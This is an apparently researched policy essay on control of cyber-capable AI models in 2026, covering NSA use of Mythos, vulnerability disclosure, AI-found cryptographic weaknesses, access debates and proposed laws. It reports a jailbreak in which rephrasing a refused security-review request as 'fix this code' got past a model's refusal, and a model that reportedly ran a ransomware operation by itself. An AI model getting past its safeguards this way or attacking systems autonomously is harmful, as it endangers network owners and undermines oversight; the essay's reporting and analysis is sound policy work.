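Power also moved within the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had been the main body testing models before release and publishing the results. A week after the signing, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, Hindustan Times reported. The centre kept testing internally. Some officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI was among the companies that told the administration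 the centre should keep its power.

### One agency with three jobs

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order lets the head of an intelligence agency decide which models are covered, rather than a civilian regulator such as NIST. Many people's main objection to government control starts with this arrangement, because the NSA protects American military networks and breaks into foreign ones, and now also judges the models that are useful for both.

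Imagine that the NSA receives a new model on 1 February and finds a flaw in a router that American hospitals and a foreign army both use. Telling the manufacturer at once would help protect the hospitals, but keeping the flaw secret would help the agency spy on the army. Its officials are also helping to choose the partners who will get the model in March, and each added partner makes it more likely that someone else will find and report the flaw. The agency therefore has a motive to keep the list short, though it is not known whether it has ever acted on such a motive.

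The NSA has had Mythos since the spring. The Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist* cites an April Axios report that the agency was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon did so after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The ban did not apply to the NSA's use of the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

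The NSA first used the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems, then in Microsoft's, and by June had begun to explore offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) recounted that the agency had reportedly found several vulnerabilities in its own defences.

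There is less evidence that the NSA uses Mythos for offence. In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model and adapt it to particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarised the report and said it was unclear whether the NSA was using Mythos in live operations or whether the engineers were helping with any. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story, and Anthropic did not comment. Several outlets then ran headlines about Mythos and NSA hacking, but they were repeating the Financial Times and are not independent evidence. The NSA's job includes hacking, so it has probably considered using Mythos for that, but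 no public evidence shows that it has broken into anything with the model.

### Report the flaw or keep it

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell companies such as Microsoft about flaws that the NSA finds in their systems. Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days to use against foreign targets and disclose others to the companies concerned, as IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now* explained during Trump's first term. The process grew out of the difficulty of handling flaws that, according to Healey and Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026), were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted the vendor to know.

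The White House published a charter for the process in 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a board that includes representatives of the Treasury, the Commerce Department, Homeland Security, the NSA and the CIA. For the router, the board would ask how many people depend on it, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it and what the United States would learn by exploiting it. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the manufacturer gets a report and can write a patch. The charter makes the NSA the board's secretariat, and it allows exceptions for flaws that the government must keep confidential under agreements with partners. The charter is executive branch policy, so a president can change it without Congress.

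On paper, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process applies to a zero-day that the NSA finds with Mythos. It does not apply when Anthropic or one of its partners finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor, because the government then has no decision to make. A flaw that reaches federal agencies through Gold Eagle has features of both cases. The vendor also learns of it, but may need weeks to write a patch, and customers may need months to install it. The executive order does not forbid agencies from exploiting the flaw in the meantime, and it does not mention the process.

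The process also deals with flaws one at a time and doesn't cover who may use a model that finds thousands. Anthropic's partners had reported 129,000 flaws by October. If government agencies found a tenth as many, a board that spent ten minutes on each would need more than a year of full working days. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change because AI will soon discover a very large number of flaws.

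The flood also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret at all. A secret flaw is useful only until someone else finds it, and once many organisations have capable models, somebody soon will. An agency that can find new flaws easily also loses less when it discloses an old one. Both are reasons to disclose, except in the weeks when the government has a model and almost nobody else does. During those weeks, others are least likely to find a flaw the NSA has kept secret, so the NSA gains most from not disclosing it.

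### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

In the second half of 2026 the government had to decide what to say about a different kind of flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so vendors can't fix them by correcting their code, and everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them.

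The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced in a joint statement that AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The NSA sounded more worried in its own notice, calling the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger methods, and to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix at once, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported.

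Neither the government nor the companies have named the weak methods, but they are probably among those that the proposed remedy, post-quantum cryptography, would replace. These older methods let two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key or prove their identities. The newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say they rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. According to experts cited in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, future quantum computers are likely to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used older method. No official has confirmed that it is one of the weak methods.

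It is also uncertain how close anyone is to a practical attack. The companies told the government that they had not broken current encryption but might be close to being able to with enough computing power, according to an Axios report summarised in *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi* on the Turkish site Haberler. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid.

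A US official told Hindustan Times that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the cryptographic result Anthropic had published on 30 November, and the companies said in their statement that the two are unrelated. The published result describes a technique that future quantum computers could use against lattice cryptography, a branch of the newer, post-quantum methods. That threat is largely hypothetical for now.

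The warning is urgent even without a working attack, because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting such data. A June order had given federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move certain important systems to post-quantum cryptography, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

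Before the public warning, the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research or leave it to small, tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which drew on the Financial Times. Axios reported that the NSA also made the request to Google, examines unreleased models more widely than the public knew, and sometimes slows their development. Nobody outside knows which companies complied. OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to confirm on 5 December that their tests continue, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

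Replacing the internet's cryptography is the best case so far for government control. It takes cloud providers, chip designers, banks and power companies, and the administration could bring them together faster than two rival AI developers could. The NSA also urged everyone to adopt methods it will find harder to break, even though weak cryptography helps it read foreign messages, which suggests that the agency doesn't care only about spying.

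The evidence does not entirely clear the NSA. At least two companies already knew of the weaknesses, so the agency could not count on keeping them secret. Because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, outsiders cannot work out how long the NSA knew before it warned the public. If research continues only in teams that coordinate with the NSA, the agency will be among the first to learn of the next weakness, whatever the reason for its request.

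### The case for combining offence and defence

Supporters reply that the NSA should handle both offence and defence because they need the same knowledge. According to Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*, a source close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that stronger defences require offensive capabilities because America's adversaries may build similar tools. The technical part of this argument is right, since defenders and attackers need much the same scripts, and the NSA reportedly found holes in its own defences by attacking them with Mythos. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may also see which tools adversaries are preparing, and can then warn the likely targets.

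These are good reasons to let the NSA use the models and have its experts help test them, but they do not show that its director should have the last word on which models are covered. Civilian testers can run benchmarks that measure, for example, how many exploits a model can write. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing Mythos Preview before the order, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which is not an intelligence agency, publishes its own results. The NSA could still tell civilian officials in confidence that an applicant works for a hostile state. Under the order, the NSA director must consult the head of CISA and the White House advisers about each designation, but can overrule all of them.

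## The view that defenders everywhere should have access

Many security professionals object to any short list of approved defenders, whether a company or the NSA draws it up. Most people who maintain software work for organisations that would never be on one. Open-source advocates agree, because they already rely on strangers to find and fix flaws in shared code. Free-market groups add that controls hold back honest firms more than criminals. All three groups want anyone who defends a system to have the best models without waiting to be chosen. They disagree on whether users should get a filtered model, prove who they are, or download the model and run it themselves.

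### The open letter of June 2026

On 12 June an export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Two days later Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, and a group of colleagues published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media later counted 126. They included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, and Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, both signed.

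The signers asked the government to lift the order and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*. They wanted democratic rule-making, time for companies to fix a problem and restrictions no wider than public safety requires, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026). iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that the signers disagreed about whether AI should have rules at all but agreed on how officials should make them.

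The signers' main evidence was that other models could do the same work. They accepted that Mythos models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that the models are "uniquely good" at it. Many signers used other models for security audits every day. They said the jailbreak behind the order only let users review code for security, which GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could also do.

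One signer, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, had seen more than the others because Anthropic had shown her the research paper that prompted the order. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. When Fable refused to "review the code for security issues", they asked it to "fix this code" instead, then turned the output into scripts that test the patches, which took several manual steps. Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing code.

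She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, which would mean the other signers were judging it second-hand. Their comparison holds up well for American models, but less well for Chinese models once the task goes beyond reviewing code. UC Berkeley researchers found that Mythos Preview could exploit 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 could exploit 120 (Cleaveland, *Project Kaleidoscope*, 2026). Kimi K3, released a month after the letter, did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 browser tasks, while the leading American models, tested without their outer safeguards, did so in 20 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

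Stamos himself distinguished between the two skills, telling Axios that Fable could write a proof of concept for a flaw but only the Mythos models could turn it into a fully autonomous attack. That is a better argument for restoring Fable than for restoring Mythos, and the signers asked for both. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some signers of playing down a capability they had earlier presented as a threat.

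### Attackers who already get in

The technical argument for wide access runs as follows:

1. An attacker needs one way into a network, while its defenders have to close all of them.
2. Most attackers can already find a way in without the best models.
3. Withholding the models therefore costs attackers little, and costs defenders their best chance of catching up.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe draws on a long career in the industry to support the second premise. When his employers had testers attack the company network, the testers reached their goals alarmingly often. He argues that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI would by now have caused a visible jump in breaches, and he saw none. Defenders, by contrast, might eventually have a hundred AI agents finding and repairing flaws for every human engineer. Saxe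 thinks that only a large and varied group of users, including students and hobbyists, will work out how to build such systems.

But the first premise supports the opposite conclusion equally well, and Anthropic uses the same asymmetry to argue for a head start. So the case for wide access depends on whether attackers already have enough ways in. That is plausible for a school whose staff reuse leaked passwords, but less so for a well-defended bank, where a criminal may lack a working exploit that a strong model could write.

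Saxe's missing surge is real evidence, but it comes from a period when only about 200 organisations had Mythos, so it can't show what would happen if everyone did. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) expect attackers to gain more in the short term, although wide access may help defenders in the long run. They stress that far less skilled people can now run an attack. Their examples include a ransomware operation, documented in July, that a language model carried out entirely by itself. One case is not a surge, but it points to a gap in Saxe's argument, since his evidence is mostly about people who could already break into networks. He has promised to say so if the evidence ever favours locking a model down.

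### Schools, water utilities and small software projects

A second argument is about who gets left out:

1. Whoever chooses the users of a restricted model starts with large organisations.
2. Criminals turn to the targets that are still easy to attack.
3. Restriction therefore leaves schools, hospitals and small software projects exposed, while security work and customers move to a few large firms.

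In May, attackers used a flaw in Canvas, which schools use to run their courses, to steal enrolment details and private messages. According to Cleaveland, the attack disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 schools, colleges and universities. She expects the new models to do the most harm to organisations like these, and to food banks, volunteer fire departments and rural water utilities. Moussouris predicts in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. In her view, these organisations also got a worse public model in July, because Anthropic brought Fable back with filters that sent more routine coding and debugging to the weaker Opus 4.8.

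Cleaveland doesn't think handing these organisations a model would solve the problem, because a dentist's office that keeps postponing its software updates is not going to train and run its own AI agents. She cites a study by the Cyber Readiness Institute in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a security programme as those working alone. Ellis (2026), in *Fragile Foundations*, also looks beyond models, arguing that most of the fixes for water, power and emergency care come from engineering. For example, if a water plant's staff can run the pumps by hand, the town still has water after an attack, whatever model the attacker used.

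Access would help the people who write the software more, such as the company behind Canvas. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, argues that the real danger is the underfunded code that systems around the world depend on. He is chief technology officer at Mozilla, whose Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single release. Few open-source projects have a team like that, and by late May maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them under Anthropic's programme. Giving more people the model would add to this backlog unless they also submitted fixes.

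Cleaveland proposes giving early access to regional security centres and low-cost service providers, which would then work on behalf of schools and utilities. A developer could do this by admitting a few hundred well-chosen helpers. The plight of poor defenders is therefore a strong reason to expand the access list, change who is on it, and pay people to do the work, but a weaker reason to have no list.

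### Encryption, hacking tools and the value of delay

The historical argument is that controls on software rarely last:

1. Once people know that a piece of software can exist, others can copy or rebuild it.
2. A control binds only those who obey it or whom its authors can reach.
3. After a while, the control therefore holds back honest users and hardly anyone else.

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services used weak encryption. Luta Security recalls that attackers welcomed this. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their control list, in terms so broad that they also covered incident response and vulnerability reports. After researchers and large vendors protested, the United States declined to implement the text as written, and negotiators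 narrowed it, Happe and colleagues report. Saxe adds that people at first feared Metasploit, a public toolkit for running exploits, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes. Defenders now use both routinely.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the same result for AI. It argues that export controls work when inspectors can visit a warehouse and check serial numbers, but a cloud account requires little more than an email address, and cheap software can disguise the user's location. This is a good objection to sorting users by nationality. But the provider of a hosted model can still shut it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable in one evening. Nobody could have done that to encryption code once it was on people's computers.

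Rivals therefore have to build a similar model themselves, which takes months. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that they may not need one as large. It attributes much of Mythos' success to the system around the model, including its computing power and its tools for testing software, and says a smaller model in an expertly built system might do comparable work at lower cost. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, presented this as a possibility, not a test result.

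Supporters of restriction reply that a head start of a few months may be enough. A six-month delay helps far more just after a capability appears, while old programs are still full of flaws that earlier tools missed, than two years later. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman gives this as the reason the company released its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders first, and he expects the advantage to be short. Krikorian concedes that a control can provide "friction and time" but does not count that as safety.

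The precedents are good evidence against permanent controls. They are much weaker evidence against a short delay, because neither the encryption controls nor the Wassenaar controls were meant to hold a tool back for half a year while people fixed the vulnerabilities it could exploit.

### Filters, identity checks or downloadable models

The most cautious form of wide access is to release a model to everyone with filters meant to block attacks. The letter's signers were defending a model released this way when they asked for Fable back. The approach works only if the filters can withstand jailbreaks and distinguish a request to repair code from a request to attack it. Moussouris' example suggests that the two requests can be identical. She would keep some filters and drop those most likely to block defenders.

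In July, Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion that OpenAI later traced to its own models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to reconstruct the attack by sending material from a log of more than 17,000 events to hosted frontier models. The providers' filters blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Looser filters would have let them use the hosted models, but would also have helped any attacker who claimed to be investigating an incident.

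In April OpenAI wrote that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to verify professionals on a large scale, using objective criteria and identity checks that would be automated over time and would admit legitimate defenders large and small. This can work only if a person's identity is a fair guide to how they will use the model, and if monitoring catches people who pass the checks but misuse the model. Freelancers, graduate students and clinics abroad must also be able to pass the checks.

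They must also be finished before an emergency. After the Hugging Face attack, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, complained that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way around the filters, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access now cover such work. But Anthropic aims to decide on an application in two days, and the intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Brockman therefore advises security teams to apply and practise before an incident.

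With open weights, no one has to apply for access and no provider can block the work. A company under attack can keep its logs and stolen passwords on its own computers, and no government order can switch the model off. Krikorian argues that openness has consistently favoured defenders because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), he also said that American AI companies would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. He may well be right, but a commercial motive for the lobbying wouldn't make the safety objection wrong.

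The objection to open weights is that a release cannot be undone. A developer can withdraw *trusted access* by closing an account, and can release more later if it has been too cautious, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can also get around the built-in safeguards with further training or jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Kimi K3's users would not need to bypass safeguards, since the model helped the institute's testers with exploits and attacks without objecting. The case for open weights therefore needs a stronger assumption than the case for filters or verification, namely that defenders gain more than attackers even when every attacker has the model and nobody is monitoring its use.

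Releasing a model's weights changes little if equally capable weights are already public. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, seems to reason this way. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, this lowered the score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so even a developer trying to limit its model's hacking ability planned to give the public, including attackers, a better hacking tool than its last one.

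## The view that binding law and independent checks are needed

People who want binding law object more to a company or an agency controlling the list of approved users than to the list's length, since a longer list would leave that control in place. They argue that nobody should hold this much power over other people's security without published standards, an outside assessment and a right of appeal.

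The institutions now making these decisions have a stake in the result. A developer earns more from a wide release, and the NSA may want the model for its own hacking. Both may be honest, but the law requires even honest companies to hire auditors, because shareholders can't tell from outside which companies are honest. A hospital that Anthropic turns down likewise can't tell whether the decision was made honestly. Voluntary promises help less than a statute, because a company can rewrite its policy overnight and a president can replace an executive order, while changing a statute takes a vote in Congress.

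Binding law would also protect developers from arbitrary treatment by officials. EFF, a digital-rights group, complains that the Trump administration has generally kept AI regulation light but has "repeatedly singled out one AI company", Anthropic, "for arbitrary, heavy-handed rules and sanctions". If a statute specified the grounds on which officials could stop a model, Anthropic could ask a judge to decide whether those grounds applied.

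### Amodei's case for testing before release

The best-known proposal comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he published it on 10 June, two days before the export order against his company's newest models.

Amodei explains that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear, so stricter rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He concluded from Mythos Preview that the cyber risk had arrived. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards.

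Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four risks: offensive cyber operations, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer.

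A government agency would then review the results. It could act if the developer had skipped a step, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

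To prevent political favouritism, Anthropic suggests several limits that lawmakers could combine. One would make the agency go to court for every remedy. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, which could delay action against a real danger. If the evaluator missed a model's ability to break into power companies and the NSA discovered it a week later, the agency could not act until the developer or an evaluator had confirmed the discovery.

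The framework is also weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. Anthropic's evaluator would review periodic risk reports, but would not have to finish a review before a particular release. Developers would have to publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, only for models on general release. Mythos Preview would not have needed one, though the six-monthly report would have covered it.

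OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release at all, and most of the institutions the plan relies on do not exist yet.

### Licences and audits

Under licensing in the strict sense, a developer may not release a model without official permission. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal came close to this. It would require developers of advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. They would also have to submit plans for reducing risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

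The main House proposal relies on audits instead. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced its provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee each year before developing or operating a frontier model. The statement covers owners and contact details, not safety, so the requirement is closer to registering a company than to licensing a product.

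The bill requires two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows that framework. Because a company can pass this audit easily by promising little, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

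The Commerce Department would license these verifiers and could revoke their licences. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether that is enough. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill itself would not require a developer to make the recommended repairs, although the department's regulations could.

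Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests better arrangements, in which an industry fund could pay evaluators and the government could assign highly rated ones at random. The standard is also loose enough that two competent verifiers could easily disagree. They must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could mean weighing thousands of repaired flaws against a small chance of a blackout.

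### A power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This includes a model providing help with cyber weapons that is not publicly available, or carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

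Suppose the Secretary decides on 1 March that criminals are about to use a new model to shut down a power grid. A provisional order can take effect that day, without warning if there is no time to give one. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, where officials must hand over the information they relied on and show that the evidence supports the order. The Secretary has 30 days to rule on the request, and the provisional order lapses by 15 April.

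After that, the Secretary needs a final order with written reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

An order can apply to particular users, so the Secretary could cut off the public but let power companies keep the model. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers, but officials could try to get around it by giving a different reason.

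The bill does much less to check the government's own use of models. It excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so verifiers would have no duty to examine what the NSA does with a model. It also gives hearings only to developers. A hospital that is refused access to a model by its developer has no appeal under this bill or under Anthropic's framework. Both proposals deal better with whether a model is safe enough to release than with who should get it first.

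A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). It would also require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their models.

### Reports of incidents and dangerous abilities

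Tests before release will miss some dangers. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, wants developers to report what goes wrong afterwards, so that government and the public can learn as the technology changes.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would give developers seven days to report certain incidents and dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Secretary would first decide which models and developers the law covers. Those developers would have to report attempts by a model to evade human control, serious attempts to steal its parameters, and disasters that only luck prevented. They would also have to report a model's ability to speed up serious attacks on important software, even if nobody had used that ability. Under such a law, Anthropic would probably have had to report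 Mythos Preview's skill with exploits within a week of recognising it.

If a report describes an imminent or continuing danger, the Secretary must inform ten members of Congress, including the leaders of both parties, within 48 hours. A developer that fails to report can be fined up to $2 million a day. The government may not use honest reports to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. It may still use the information to prevent harm, but the bill creates no new power to stop a model.

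The FRONTIER Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours but a narrower list of events, such as stolen parameters, loss of control and actual catastrophic harm, which does not include a new hacking ability. The two bills would work better together than alone, because officials would get early warning from one and the power to act from the other.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. The House sent the AI Incident Reporting Act to committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026) and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If the bills don't pass before this Congress ends in January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

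Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but President Trump can still veto what they pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in frontier safety in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

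Much of the argument is about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she has not published the full text. Anthropic accepts federal limits on state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposal.

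*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act also omits the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. An engineer could report an incident to the government in confidence, but the bill would not protect her if her employer found out and dismissed her.

### European and state law now

The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and its signatories must assess four risks, including cyber offence. METR (2025), a research group that tests frontier models, has drafted an example safety framework that a developer could write under the code.

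Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can test a model itself and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026. But a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market. A model offered only to American partners may fall outside those duties, even if it could break into European networks.

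California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. It covers hacking only narrowly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the clause on helping people make weapons covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A criminal who directs a model through an attack step by step could fall outside the definition. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by adding cyber weapons. Anthropic's SB 53 framework covers cyber offence anyway.

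New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for incident reports | Highest fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
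| EU AI Act | In force | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, in an emergency |
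| AI Incident Reporting Act | In House committee | 7 days, or sooner in an emergency | $2 million a day | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | 15 days | Rises with global revenue | Yes |

### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

Four nonprofit groups want a court to limit AI developers without waiting for Congress. On 12 November the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They are asking for an order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model, Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

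The groups rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets plaintiffs enforce standards from other areas of law. They invoke the state's policies on safe frontier AI, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers, and cite the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* describes the groups' claim that they had to divert resources from other work. They probably make this claim because private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association.

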